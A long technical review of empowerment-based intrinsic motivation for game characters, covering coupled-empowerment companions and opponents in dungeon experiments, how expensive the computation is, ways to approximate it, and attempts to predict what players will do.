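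The trust rule covers only fatal actions, so when it is combined with the health correction, the companion can still have a reason to avoid the player's line of fire. If the companion has two health points out of two, a shot from the player leaves it alive at half health with 1.00 bits, and the rule doesn't exclude the shot. The expected value of staying in the line of fire is then 2.10 bits, still less than 2.32. Before the health correction, a wound would have made no difference at such a short lookahead. The health correction makes the companion a better bodyguard, but it also gives it a new, though weaker, reason to be wary of the player.

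The trust rule also removes only the player's possible attacks on the companion, not the companion's possible attacks on the player, which had lowered the player's empowerment in the first scenario. Guckelsberger and colleagues recognised that the rule was minimal and proposed extending trust to helpful and harmful effects on both characters, with each action's probability depending on how much it changes empowerment. They also wanted to apply trust when calculating empowerment itself, not only when averaging over the player's next move.

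### When both are in danger

In the last scenario, one enemy threatens the companion while another threatens the player, and the companion can't deal with both at once. Guckelsberger and colleagues ran two versions.

In one version, the player had enough health to survive a shot. The companion first escaped its own attacker and let the player take the hit, then killed the player's attacker before a second shot could be fatal. The companion and the remaining enemy then chased each other until the companion killed it. Salge and Polani pointed out that a strict ranking that always put the human's safety first would have forbidden letting the player get hit, although a player may well prefer losing a health point to losing a companion.

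In the other version, the player had one health point left, and the companion sacrificed itself to save the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues took this as confirmation that the companion respected the order of its duties. They reported this result for the default settings with a player weight above 0.5, but the default weight was exactly 0.5, so it is unclear whether the standard companion would have done the same.

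The health correction makes this result depend on the player's maximum health. Suppose an unhurt companion can save either itself or the player, both stand on open floor, and the simulation continues after a death. Transfer empowerment disappears whichever of them dies, so it doesn't affect the choice. Saving itself is worth 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.46. If the player has one health point out of a maximum of two, the player's empowerment is 1.00 bits, so saving the player is worth 0.5 × 1.00, or 0.50, and the companion sacrifices itself. If the maximum is four, one health point gives the player only 0.50 bits, so saving the player is worth 0.25 and the companion lets the player die. The player weight would have to exceed 0.93 for the companion to save the player in that case.

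These one-step figures are simpler than the game's own calculation, which covered the next two steps and included shooting. But the tension comes from the correction itself, which makes a wounded player worth less to the companion just when the player most needs help.

### How much the additions take from a generic motive

Empowerment interested game researchers because it seemed to need little preparation. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), by Salge, Glackin and Polani, lists the requirements for a good formula for intrinsic motivation: it should be independent of any task, computable from the agent's own perspective, sensitive to the agent's body, and applicable to many combinations of sensors and actions "without external tuning". Salge and Polani gave a similar list three years later, but the last condition had become "without or with little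 external tuning". The dungeon companion doesn't meet the stricter condition, and may or may not meet the looser one, depending on how one counts its additions.

In 2016, Guckelsberger and colleagues called health-performance consistency a heuristic for companions with too short a lookahead. In 2018 they repeated that it was "not a necessity", because a long enough lookahead would capture the eventual effects of a wound. This is right if a wounded player can survive fewer further attacks, since a program that looks far enough ahead will then find fewer outcomes for that player.

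But the shortcut and the long calculation may produce different behaviour. The corrected companion assumes that a wounded player's actions often fail, which is false in this game, so it may rule out an escape that the player could easily manage. And if a long lookahead would have made the companion overcautious, as its designers feared, the correction avoids that problem as well as saving time.

Health-performance consistency also requires someone to identify the number that represents health. Guckelsberger and colleagues had criticised an earlier system by Forgette and Katchabaw on similar grounds. Its characters acted to satisfy desires such as hunger and social contact, so the system depended on the meaning of its sensor readings, which made it unsuitable for games whose content changes. The objection applies less strongly to health-performance consistency, because the formula would work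 equally well with fuel or oxygen. But in a generated game, something still has to identify the right quantity and determine whether a high value is good or bad.

The trust rule is almost the reverse case. Guckelsberger and colleagues considered this kind of coordination strictly necessary for supportive behaviour. That is a considerable concession, since it means that maximising the three kinds of empowerment isn't enough to make a good companion. Yet the rule is quite general, because it identifies a betrayal by its effect on the companion's empowerment and doesn't refer to guns. It would also cover a player who pushed the companion off a cliff or locked it in a burning room, if the game allowed that.

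The rule doesn't determine whom the companion should trust, so a designer has to specify that the player is a friend and the enemies are not. In a game where players may betray their companions, assuming goodwill would leave the companion exposed, and even a well-meaning player can fire carelessly down a corridor. Salge and Polani thought that a similar assumption would let a real robot concentrate on actual threats instead of hedging against malevolent or negligent people, but with a robot, negligence may be an actual threat. Guckelsberger and colleagues also suggested learning how a particular player behaves. This would be safer than assuming goodwill, but the companion would need data about the player before it could behave well.

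The weights are harder to defend as a small adjustment. In the rule's favour, one set of values worked in all the scenarios, apart from the doubt about the sacrifice. But those values were at the edge of what worked. The transfer weight had to be at least 0.3 in the corridor, and the player weight reportedly had to be more than 0.5 in the double threat. Guckelsberger and colleagues later described the weights as a feature rather than a burden, because a designer can use them to give characters different personalities. That is a reasonable view of a design tool, but it implies that the formula alone doesn't determine the character's behaviour.

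Salge and Polani asked whether any weighting could be non-arbitrary. They rejected a strict ranking of the three terms, which Guckelsberger and colleagues had proposed, because some action will nearly always raise the human's empowerment slightly, so the program would rarely use the other two terms. They conjectured instead that all three motives come down to the human's empowerment over a long enough period. A robot that foresaw the person's future needs would keep itself in working order and stay within reach, because a broken or absent robot can't help. If so, the weights are a substitute for foresight, and a better calculation could do without them. Testing this hypothesis would require much longer lookaheads than the dungeon companion had.

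The designer's choice of sensors raises a similar problem. Salge and Polani suggested choosing sensors that correspond to abilities worth preserving, but someone has to judge which abilities those are. They also preferred reversing the transfer term. The dungeon companion maximised its influence on the player, whereas they wanted a robot to maximise the person's influence on it. Both versions keep the two together, but their version gives the robot no incentive to take control away from the person.

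More recent work still involves these choices. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes intrinsic motivations as incentives that are "not engineered", but designers still decide whether each agent maximises its own empowerment or another agent's. It also reports that the choice of sensor matters. In an earlier flocking model, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach moved together in one direction. In the newer model, agents that maximised their own empowerment split into two groups heading opposite ways. The models differ in more than their sensors, so the contrast doesn't isolate the sensor's effect, but it shows that two closely related motives can produce very different behaviour.

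A commercial game would probably need further additions. Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledged that the industry wants predictable characters, and suggested that designers could forbid certain behaviours or fix the companion's behaviour before release.

Even so, the companion required much less instruction than a scripted one. The same rule made it shoot an attacker, follow the player through a corridor and step out of the way, although the program described none of these behaviours. The evidence that the rule would work in other games is weaker. Salge told CORDIS that his team could change the game's rules and add new elements, and that the companion would adapt. But the four scenarios of 2016 all used the same mechanics, and Guckelsberger and colleagues left traps, door openers and shared resources such as health packs for later work. They varied the terrain and the characters' abilities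 in 2018, but tested an opponent rather than a companion.

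## Turning the same rule into an opponent

For their 2018 study of opponents, Guckelsberger and colleagues kept the dungeon, the turn-taking and the three terms of the companion's rule, and reversed the sign of one weight. The character still prefers actions that leave it with more empowerment of its own and more influence on the player, but the player's empowerment now counts against an action. With the default weights, the rule is:

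score(a) = 0.5 · E[opponent] − 0.5 · E[player] + 0.1 · E[transfer]

This is called coupled empowerment minimisation. The transfer term stays positive because an opponent, like a companion, has to remain within reach of the player. The opponent looks three steps ahead, one more than the companion.

The idea goes back to a 2016 paper on machines as artistic partners, in which Guckelsberger and colleagues distinguished two kinds of antagonism. "Positive" antagonism restricts a person temporarily so that they learn to cope with it. For example, a drawing program might show its human partner the canvas only in greyscale to make them practise painting in shades of grey. "Negative" antagonism makes the restriction permanent and amounts to sabotage. It may be hard for a machine to judge when a restriction has served its purpose, so the researchers suggested plain minimisation as a shortcut to the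 positive kind. The 2018 rule also doesn't specify when the opponent should stop restricting the player.

### How it differs from an opponent that plays to win

Most automated opponents work towards a quantity that a designer has chosen, such as the player's health or the score. An opponent that minimises the player's health gains from blocking a doorway only if the designer also rewards it for that or it can foresee a later chance to attack. One that minimises the player's empowerment gains immediately, because the player can then reach fewer places. Pinning the player in a corner or pushing them somewhere with no way back helps it for the same reason. The player's health matters to it only indirectly, mostly through health-performance consistency, which makes a wounded player's actions fail more often in its calculation.

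The player term doesn't favour killing the player over leaving them alive but unable to affect anything, because both reduce the player's empowerment to zero. It also gives the opponent no special reason to guard the exit, because a win counts as just one more outcome the player could reach.

Guckelsberger and colleagues contrasted this with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Designers typically use it to make an opponent as effective as possible. The researchers thought this made opponents blunt and one-sided, and they wanted opponents that adapt when the game changes and seem to players to have their own goals.

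An opponent is not always meant to be effective. *AI-Based Game Design Patterns* (Treanor, Zook and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes an "adversary", which tries to win a contest, from a "villain", which tries to give the player an experience such as tension or excitement. A chess program is an adversary, while the alien in the horror game *Alien: Isolation* is a villain. The alien hunts the player, visibly searches for them and gradually learns the tricks they repeat, but its designers kept it from using the best strategy, which would always kill the player. The paper compares a villain to an actor who pulls punches while playing a character in the story.

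The empowerment minimiser doesn't try to win, and its rule doesn't take the player's feelings into account. If it makes a good villain, that is because restricting someone's options often creates an interesting challenge, or because the designer has arranged the level so that the player can still get through.

### The corridor with the new weights

In the earlier corridor example, the player stood at the closed end of a corridor and the companion stood in the only way out. The companion stepped aside. The same positions and the same numbers of bits give these scores for an opponent:

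| NPC's position | Companion | Default opponent | "Daredevil" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the exit | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| First cell of the room | 1.44 | 0.82 | −0.84 |
| One cell further in | 1.26 | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| Two cells further in | 0.96 | 0.66 | −1.00 |

The default opponent also leaves the exit, because it gains more from its own freedom than it loses by ending the blockade. Leaving raises its empowerment from 1 bit to 2.32 bits, which adds 0.66 to its score at a weight of 0.5. Letting the player move subtracts only 0.50, and the transfer term adds a little.

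The opponent isn't helping the player, though. If the player steps forward, the opponent scores 0.70 for staying in the first cell of the room and 0.53 for backing away, so it stays, whereas the companion retreated at this point. The player has gained one cell of corridor but still can't enter the room.

The daredevil has weights of 0 for itself, −1 for the player and 0.1 for transfer. It stays in the exit and traps the player, because nothing it could gain in the room makes up for giving the player a choice. Guckelsberger and colleagues give its weight on itself as 0 in one place and 0.1 in another, but it stays in the exit with either value (with 0.1, staying scores 0.20 and leaving −0.61). The trapped player already has zero empowerment in this simplified calculation, so the daredevil would have no reason to shoot.

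### Hunting in a walled arena

In the 2018 game, the player had to reach a goal tile. By default, the player and the NPC could only idle and move, had two health points each, and could see three cells in any direction unless a wall was in the way. The experimenters controlled the player, added abilities and hazards, and watched what the NPC did with them.

The first experiment took place in an arena divided by a wall, with a narrow gap at each end. The opponent started in the upper half and the player in the lower half. The opponent's empowerment was low beside the walls and lowest in the gaps, so it peaked in the middle of each half. The transfer term pulled the opponent towards the player, but it would have had to pass through a gap to reach them.

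When the experimenters gave the opponent a ranged attack without changing the weights, it stayed in its own half and killed the player with two shots if the player came in. Guckelsberger and colleagues called this type the "opportunist". The companion had followed the player through a similar bottleneck in its corridor scenario, and the weights may explain why the opponent didn't. The companion weighted transfer one and a half times as heavily as its own empowerment, whereas the opponent weighted it a fifth as heavily.

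The daredevil weights produced the opposite behaviour. The opponent went through the gap, chased the player and shot. When the player was also given a ranged attack, the opponent began to dodge and keep its distance. This required no explicit instruction that the player was now dangerous, because the forward model included the new attack and the risk of being shot lowers a character's expected future empowerment.

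The first experiment produced two recognisable types of enemy from one formula, but the designer had to change the weights to turn one into the other, and in that respect was still choosing the behaviour. The second experiment is better evidence of adaptation because the experimenters mostly changed the game and kept the weights the same.

### Lava, pushing and flying

The two characters faced each other on a platform surrounded by lava, which took away one health point for each time step a character stood in it. Each character had four health points, to allow for longer fights. The opponent's own empowerment was lower in the lava and fell further with distance from the platform, because fewer sequences of moves would get it back to the platform alive.

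When the opponent could only idle or move, it walked up to the player and got in the way. This was the most it could do to reduce the player's options.

The experimenters then let the opponent push, which means moving into the next cell and shoving whoever is there one cell further, if there is room. The opponent now pushed the player into the lava and blocked every path the player tried back to the platform, until the player died. This behaviour followed from the rule, because a player in the lava loses health with every step and has fewer and fewer ways out. The designer of a scripted enemy would have had to foresee that pushing and lava could be combined in this way.

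Another version gave the characters unequal abilities. The opponent could fly over the lava unharmed and shoot from a distance, while the player stayed on the ground and could hit only an adjacent character. The opponent escaped over the lava when the player attacked and came back to shoot when the player turned away. Because the lava could not harm it, only the walls and the player limited its options.

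In the last version, both characters could push and strike at close range, and the opponent hit the player and shoved them into the lava. The experimenters then put a recharging tile, which restores health, in the middle of the platform. Although the program contained no instruction to retreat and recover, the opponent took the tile when its health was nearly gone, pushing the player off it if necessary. A wounded character has more empowerment to gain from healing than a healthy one, so the tile counted for more in the opponent's calculation when its health was low.

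These results are stronger evidence of generality than the companion's four scenarios, because the same weights produced sensible hostile behaviour with several sets of mechanics. But the environment was still one small dungeon, and every new element affected position or health, which the characters' sensors already covered.

### The opponent that heals

The opponent behaved most strangely when it could heal the player, an ability that game designers rarely give to enemies. The experimenters returned to the version with pushing and let the opponent restore one health point per time step to an adjacent player. It still pushed the player into the lava, but began to heal them when they were about to die. By then the player had too little health to survive the walk back to the platform, so they stayed alive but could not escape.

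Guckelsberger and colleagues described this as the style of a "super-villain" and attributed it to the opponent's own empowerment, since the opponent can affect and perceive the player only while the player is alive.

A one-step calculation shows where the extra bits come from. Suppose the player is beside the opponent and will die in the next step without healing, and the opponent can idle, heal, or move to any of four cells. Idling and healing both leave the opponent in the same place, but the player survives only if the opponent heals. With the four moves, that makes six distinguishable outcomes, or 2.58 bits. Once the player is dead, healing has no effect and five outcomes are left, or 2.32 bits. Over three steps the difference can be larger, because the opponent can also push a living player.

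Any empowerment the player has left counts against the opponent's score, but by this stage little is left. In the opponent's calculation, a player with one health point out of four succeeds with only a quarter of their actions, and most sequences of moves in the lava end in death anyway. Each earlier wound reduced the player's options and still left the opponent with somebody to control. The opponent stops short of the last wound because it would leave nobody to control.

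When the experimenters checked this explanation by lowering the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, the opponent let the player die. The transfer term also favours a living player, because the opponent can't influence what a dead one perceives, but at a weight of 0.1 the term was evidently too weak to keep the player alive alone.

The sensors are also not fully separate in this case. The opponent can't see the player's health, but it still perceives whether the player is nearby and where, so its own empowerment includes power over the player's position and survival. A designer who wants the first term to cover only self-preservation would have to remove the player from that sensor, which would also remove some of the behaviour that makes the character look purposeful.

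The healing is a convincing demonstration of novelty. Guckelsberger and colleagues said that it would have surprised them even from a human opponent. It is less convincing as game design, because the player can neither win nor die and start again, and the opponent has no reason to end the situation. A villain in Treanor's sense should leave the player some way to win.

### Turrets triggered from afar

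The third experiment tested whether the opponent could attack without being near the player. The player started in a corridor covered by three turrets, two at the sides and one ahead. The opponent started in an open area on the other side of a wall, next to three tiles that fired the turrets when a character stood on them. Two passages connected the areas, and both characters could shoot.

The opponent chose its tile using the transfer term, because a distant turret has no effect on the opponent's own sensor and so its own empowerment couldn't guide the choice. The player's sensor includes the player's health, so a tile whose turret was aimed at the player gave the opponent influence over what the player perceived. This influence was greatest on and around the right tile, whose location changed as the player walked. The player term then gave the opponent a reason to fire, since a hit would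 reduce the player's empowerment.

The opponent stepped on the correct tiles and hit the player along the way to the goal. While the player was between turrets, the opponent waited between the tiles, where it could reach either quickly. As the player came near the goal, the opponent left the tiles, approached and killed the player with its own weapon. Guckelsberger and colleagues attributed this to the transfer term, although it looks like a last attempt to defend the goal. The goal was close to an open passage, so the player had come near enough for the term to draw the opponent in.

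A direct attack exposes the opponent to return fire. When the opponent started with one health point instead of two, it stayed where it was and shot from a distance because, in the calculation, it had more to lose by approaching. A human player might read this behavior as caution.

In the experiment, the opponent fired at a player on the far side of a wall, even though it could see only three cells and not through walls. The limited sensor didn't hide the player's position because the rule takes the full state of the game as its input and uses the sensors only to decide which differences count as empowerment. A human opponent in the same position would have had to guess where the player was. To let players hide, the program would need a separate estimate of where the player might be.

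### Adjusting the difficulty

An opponent that reduces the player's options as far as it can may be too hard to beat. Guckelsberger and colleagues proposed several ways to moderate it but did not test how these affect difficulty.

Designers conventionally adjust the characters' abilities to the level, for instance by shortening the range of the opponent's weapon. The opponent would adapt to its new abilities without any rewriting, but the lava experiment suggests that this won't always give fine control. One additional ability turned an opponent that only got in the player's way into one that killed the player, and the researchers remarked that tiny changes could turn the gameplay "upside down".

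A designer could also adjust the weights to make the opponent aggressive, or cautious enough to fight only when the player confronts it. These changes, too, can have abrupt effects. In the corridor example, with the other weights at their defaults, the opponent steps out if the weight on its own empowerment is above about 0.33 and traps the player if it is below. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.4 therefore has no effect there, but lowering it further to 0.3 makes escape impossible. This makes the weights better suited to choosing the type of enemy than to setting the level of difficulty.

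Designers could also give the opponent false beliefs. Noise in its model of the game would make it overconfident or unsure about what it and others can do. For example, an opponent that underestimated how often its shots hit would have less reason to attack. A bias in its model of the player would make it treat the player as a threat or as harmless. The companion's trust rule was a bias toward treating the player as harmless. Guckelsberger and colleagues expected particularly interesting results if the opponent also learned during play.

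They preferred to treat the player as an empowerment maximiser rather than as hostile, because people often avoid enemies unless fighting helps them win.

A more recent paper on adaptive enemies, *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), uses time to defeat as its main measure, citing evidence that opponents matched to a player's performance improve engagement. It gives the trained network a strategy label as an extra input, which is meant to switch its tactics. The network can use this label only if it was trained with the label and rewarded for following it. An empowerment minimiser needs no such training, and a change to its weights takes effect at its next decision. However, time to defeat gives designers a figure to aim for, while the player's remaining empowerment, measured in bits, has no established relation to how hard a fight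 feels.

### The missing players

Like the companion study, this one was exploratory and qualitative, and it used selected scenarios. Guckelsberger and colleagues couldn't try every combination of abilities, hazards and weights, so they focused on those that changed the opponent's behaviour most. In an ordinary level, the opponent might spend most of its time standing in the middle of a room.

Another problem is that the experimenters controlled the player. An opponent can only ambush a player who walks into its half of the arena, and can only fight over a recharging tile with a player who wants it. Guckelsberger and colleagues planned to use automated players to remove this bias. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents* later used them and found that the hostile setting lowered the automated player's score. The 2018 study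 also didn't run a scripted or tree-search opponent in the same scenarios, so it supports its contrast with blunter enemies only by argument.

Nobody asked players whether they enjoyed the fights, either. The paper ends with confidence that future participants won't be bored, but that is a prediction. Restricting players can spoil a game. *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world*, a survey of 250 participants about empowering and disempowering game experiences, found that the disempowering ones were often negative, though with meaningful exceptions. The survey was about feelings of power, which may not match empowerment measured in bits, but the exceptions leave open the possibility that players would enjoy the kind of villain Guckelsberger and colleagues had in mind.

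Researchers can measure how much players enjoy an opponent. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026), a review and meta-analysis of enjoyment with human and computer opponents, includes seven studies that varied the opponent's characteristics by degrees. One compared a human opponent with a fixed algorithm and one that learns. A similar test could have people play the same level against the opportunist, the daredevil and a scripted enemy, without telling them which was which.

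## Keeping the computation affordable

For people to play against such a character at normal speed, the program has to choose its actions quickly. Soemers (2016) gives a limit of 40 milliseconds per decision in general video game playing, a research field in which programs play real-time games they haven't seen before. Guckelsberger and colleagues computed every term of the coupled rule exhaustively so that they could detect small effects. They didn't aim for such speeds, and they acknowledged that the amount of computation grows exponentially.

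### Where the cost comes from

A character with |A| actions has |A|ⁿ sequences of n actions, so each extra step of lookahead multiplies the number of sequences by |A|. A dungeon opponent that can idle, shoot, heal and move in four directions has seven actions, so it has 7³ = 343 sequences at a lookahead of three steps and 7⁶ = 117,649 at six.

This is the work for one state, and the coupled rule needs empowerment in many states. The opponent's seven possible actions lead to as many as seven states in which the program computes the player's empowerment. If the player also has seven actions, the replies lead to as many as 49 states in which the program computes the opponent's own empowerment and the transfer empowerment. The other character also acts between the steps of each sequence, which splits every sequence into many possible paths:

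| Lookahead | Action sequences per state | Paths per state, with seven possible replies to each action | Paths per decision, over 56 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 49 | 2,744 |
| 2 | 49 | 2,401 | 134,456 |
| 3 | 343 | 117,649 | about 6.6 million |
| 6 | 117,649 | about 13.8 billion | about 775 billion |

The last column assumes that the program reads both characters' sensors in the same simulation, so the opponent's own term and the transfer term use the same paths. Many paths end in the same state, and a program that detects repeated states can skip some of the work. But when outcomes depend on chance, it still has to track the outcomes of each action sequence separately.

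### Exact calculation

For a single character in a deterministic game, the program only has to run every action sequence and count the distinct outcomes. Counting isn't enough for the coupled rule, even in a deterministic game, because the program treats the player's replies as random, so one action sequence can have several outcomes. Health-performance consistency adds more randomness.

In such cases the program needs the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, the standard way to compute a channel capacity. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues describe how to use it for empowerment:

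1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence a, compute how much its outcomes differ from the average outcome: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) · log2[p(s′|a) / p(s′)]. Here p(s′) is the probability of reading s′ when the character picks sequences with the current probabilities. The average of d(a) over all sequences is the current estimate of empowerment.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
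4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate barely changes.

The slippery dead end from earlier, where an attempt to move fails half the time, is a small example. When both actions are equally probable, staying has a d of 0.42 bits and trying to move has 0.21, so the estimate is 0.31 bits. Staying has the more distinctive outcome, so its probability rises to 54 per cent in the first round and eventually to 60. Both actions then have a d of 0.32 bits, which is the state's empowerment, and changing the probabilities further would not raise the estimate.

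Each round has to go through every sequence and all its possible outcomes. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out, the calculation also treats each state as an independent problem, so solving it for one cell doesn't help with the next.

### A tree search for distinct outcomes

To choose an action, the program only has to find the one that leads to the most options, not count those options exactly. In 2018, Salge and colleagues used this to reduce the computation needed in deterministic games. They adapted UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that divides its simulations between branches that have done well and branches it has rarely tried.

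In ordinary tree search, the program tries a few actions, often plays on at random, and averages the resulting rewards along the branch. Salge and colleagues had no reward to average. In their version, each pass follows the action under consideration and the n actions after it to the bottom of the tree. The program then adds the final sensor reading to a set stored at every node along the path, so each node holds the distinct readings that the search has so far reached through it.

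Once the program has tried every action at a node, it continues with the branch c that has the highest priority:

priority(c) = readings(c) / visits(c) + 0.01 · √(ln visits(root) / visits(c))

The fraction is the number of distinct readings found per visit. Without the division, a branch would score higher just because the program had visited it often. The square root slightly favours branches with few visits. After 1,000 passes, it adds about 0.008 to the priority of a branch with ten visits. Salge and colleagues chose the factor of 0.01 by experiment, and hadn't established whether the mathematics behind UCT still holds when the search counts new outcomes. When time runs out, the program picks the action with the largest set of readings, even if another action has a better ratio.

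They also tested three additions. Novelty bias gives a branch extra credit for readings that no neighbouring branch has found. In a room with one door, for example, the move through the door earns extra credit because it leads to new cells, while most other first moves lead to the same cells inside the room. Aggregated empowerment counts the readings along the way as well as the final one. This changes the quantity being estimated, but makes even a single sequence informative, since a character that dies on its second step collects fewer readings than one that keeps moving. With full branching, the program stops one step early and tries every possible last action, which takes 11 extra simulated actions in a game with 12 possible actions.

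### What the search gained and what it missed

The test game resembled *Minecraft*. The character had 12 possible actions. It could move in four directions, take or place a block in six directions, wait, or destroy the block it was carrying. Lava spread every four time steps and killed the character if the two were in adjacent cells. The sensor covered only the character's position. Salge and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of 7 × 7 × 7 cells and compared random sampling of action sequences with eight versions of the tree search.

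The unit of computation is the forward call, which advances the simulated world by one action. Exhaustive search over four steps took 22,621 calls, exactly the number of nodes in a tree that branches 12 ways at each step and has four levels below its root. This suggests that the four steps included the action being chosen. Each method then had to find the best action with half of those calls, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

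With the smallest budgets, random sampling and plain UCT were no better than guessing. They picked a best action about a quarter of the time, and on average their choices led to about 70 per cent as many reachable states as the best choice. All actions looked equal because the program had tried only one sequence per first action, and each sequence ends in one reading. Aggregated empowerment improved results at these budgets, and full branching improved them most. With medium budgets, novelty bias improved every version of the search. Near the full budget, the versions with full branching were clearly ahead, though random sampling was more competitive than it had been with smaller budgets.

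A second test shows why these averages can mislead. The character stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, and a narrow bridge led to a much larger area. Looking ten steps ahead was enough to detect the benefit of crossing, but there are about 62 billion sequences of ten actions, and only those that began with four specific moves reached the other side. With up to 10,000 forward calls, random sampling headed for the bridge in 2 per cent of 100 runs, plain UCT in fewer than 5 per cent, and the version with all three additions in 52 per cent.

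If only one of the 12 actions led towards the bridge, a blind guess would have been right 8 per cent of the time. Random sampling may have done worse because most random sequences near the bridge end in lava, which makes the approach look bad. The improved search did much better, but it still chose wrongly almost half the time, in a decision that a person looking at the map would find easy.

Salge and colleagues could compare their results with an exact answer only at four steps, and they left games with chance for later work. Leaving out chance is a serious gap for companions and opponents, because the coupled rule treats the player as random. If the search simply counted readings in such a game, changes caused by a player wandering nearby would be counted as the character's own options, whereas the exact calculation would treat the wandering as noise.

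### Cheaper estimates and their costs

Random sampling is the simplest alternative to checking every action sequence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* used it in *Minecraft*-like experiments, where choosing among 12 actions at each of 15 steps gives about 15 quadrillion possible sequences. In a deterministic game, every sampled outcome is reachable, so sampling can underestimate empowerment but never overestimate it. The outcomes it misses are usually those that require a precise series of moves, such as crossing a bridge.

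Macro-actions, which bundle several steps into one, make longer lookaheads possible. The 2013 survey describes a version by Anthony and colleagues called impoverished empowerment. The program computes all short sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and extends only those. With seven actions, keeping ten of the 343 three-step sequences and extending each by three more steps means computing 3,773 sequences instead of 117,649. The character loses any option that begins with a discarded sequence, such as walking into a dull corridor that leads to a treasure room. A little noise improves the selection because it makes sequences that end in neighbouring cells harder to tell apart than sequences that end far apart.

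A model of the player can also be used to remove unlikely replies, as Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested for their companion. If only two of the player's seven actions are plausible at each step, a three-step calculation for the opponent has 2,744 paths per state instead of 117,649. However, the character won't be ready for the player's less predictable moves. The program also shouldn't remove any of the player's actions when it computes the player's own empowerment, because the result would then measure what the player is likely to do instead of what the player could do.

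For games with continuous movement, some methods replace the list of sequences with a linear approximation of how small changes in each action would alter the future state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* applies this to a flock of 125 agents. The program adjusts each agent's mix of actions in turn, treating the others' actions as noise, until no agent can gain by changing its mix alone. The computation per round grows only with the square of the number of agents. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) uses a similar approximation inside a planner that runs while the agent moves. These approximations are unreliable in dungeon games because the state can change abruptly, since a door is either open or shut and one more wound may be fatal.

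### Learned estimators

In 2018, Guckelsberger and colleagues thought neural networks were the most promising way to speed up the coupled rule. A common approach is to train a network to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after it. If the guesses are accurate, the agent's actions have recognisable effects. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this approach gives a lower bound on empowerment. The bound is exact only if the guesses match the true probabilities and the agent uses the best possible mix of actions. Guessing the action is often easier than predicting the next state. On a grid, only one action explains a move between two particular cells, but a character in the middle could move to any of four cells.

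The bound can be very weak. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) objected in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* that many estimators measure the influence an agent has with its current behaviour, not the most it could have. Their method learns from recordings of earlier behaviour, without new play. It trains a set of skills, predicts where each would lead, and adjusts the skills to make their destinations as different as possible. A studio with play-testing records might find this useful, but Garg and colleagues used it to help agents explore in tasks with specified goals, not to control game characters.

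*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most impressive demonstration in a game. It uses Crafter, a simplified game in the style of *Minecraft* with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers. One network learns skills whose results are easy to tell apart, and the program estimates a state's empowerment from how well it can distinguish them. Another network learns to reach states where this estimate is high. The agents gathered resources, made tools and built houses at night, when enemies appear. However, Ji and colleagues restricted the sensor to the agent's inventory because they didn't want the agent to value control over its health, which could include the ability to lower it.

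These agents had no player to consider. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the learned system closest to a companion, an assistant tested in the cooking game *Overcooked* and in a grid world where it moves up to ten obstacles out of a person's way. The assistant doesn't weigh the person's influence against its own empowerment or transfer empowerment. None of these papers tests a learned estimator with the full coupled rule.

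Asking a language model to estimate empowerment isn't a reliable shortcut either. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash systematically overestimated it, even when the prompt defined empowerment and listed what to consider.

Learning also shifts much of the computation from play to training. A trained network can respond quickly, but its estimates may be wrong once a level generator introduces a new rule. This is a considerable drawback for characters meant to cope with changing games.

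### Choosing which mistakes to accept

A developer can keep the lookahead short and correct the rule where it fails, or look further ahead and accept approximate values. The two options produce mistakes that look different to a player. A character with a short lookahead ignores a bridge that is too long for it to see across, loses interest in a player who gets too far ahead, or stands on a crossing because it can't tell that moving would free the player. It makes the same mistake each time the situation recurs, so a designer can find the mistake and add a correction. But corrections have side effects, as when health-performance consistency made a badly wounded player less worth saving.

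A character with a long, sampled lookahead is more likely to be erratic. It may step towards a bridge on one turn and turn back on the next because a new sample missed the far side. If several actions are almost equally good, small errors can make it fidget. With a learned estimator, a character may move smoothly but make mistakes, such as leading the player to an area that used to offer many options but no longer does. Even a perfect long lookahead may make a companion overcautious or make all positions look equally good.

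For a small turn-based dungeon, an exact calculation that looks a few steps ahead is the better choice, because its mistakes are easier to understand and the amount of computation is manageable. It is less suitable for a building game, where digging or gathering materials may become useful only after many steps. A developer who uses an approximation there should compare it with the exact calculation on small levels, including some with a bridge or a single door, since a method that never finds the door can still get a decent average score on random levels.

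## Predicting what players will do

A character that could predict the player would have fewer player responses to simulate and would choose its own actions better. The companion and the opponent treated all of the player's actions as equally likely. If people tend to keep their options open, the program could instead assume that the player will choose actions that lead to higher empowerment, which it already computes. Designers would not have to specify what the player wants.

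### Artificial players without a goal

In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014) built an artificial player that chose its actions using only empowerment. They tested it in versions of two well-known games with the goals removed. They expected its choices to match human intuition, but the study had no human participants.

They first had to deal with a weakness of a fixed lookahead. If a program only counts the outcomes it can reach in n actions, an outcome in which the player is trapped counts as much as one in which the player is free. Soft-horizon empowerment adds a second, vaguer stretch of m actions:

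1. For each sequence of n actions, the program simulates every continuation of m further actions and records where they lead.
2. It groups the n-step sequences whose possible futures overlap. Each group represents a strategy, and the designer sets the number of groups.
3. From each group it keeps the sequence whose continuations contribute most to empowerment over all n + m steps.

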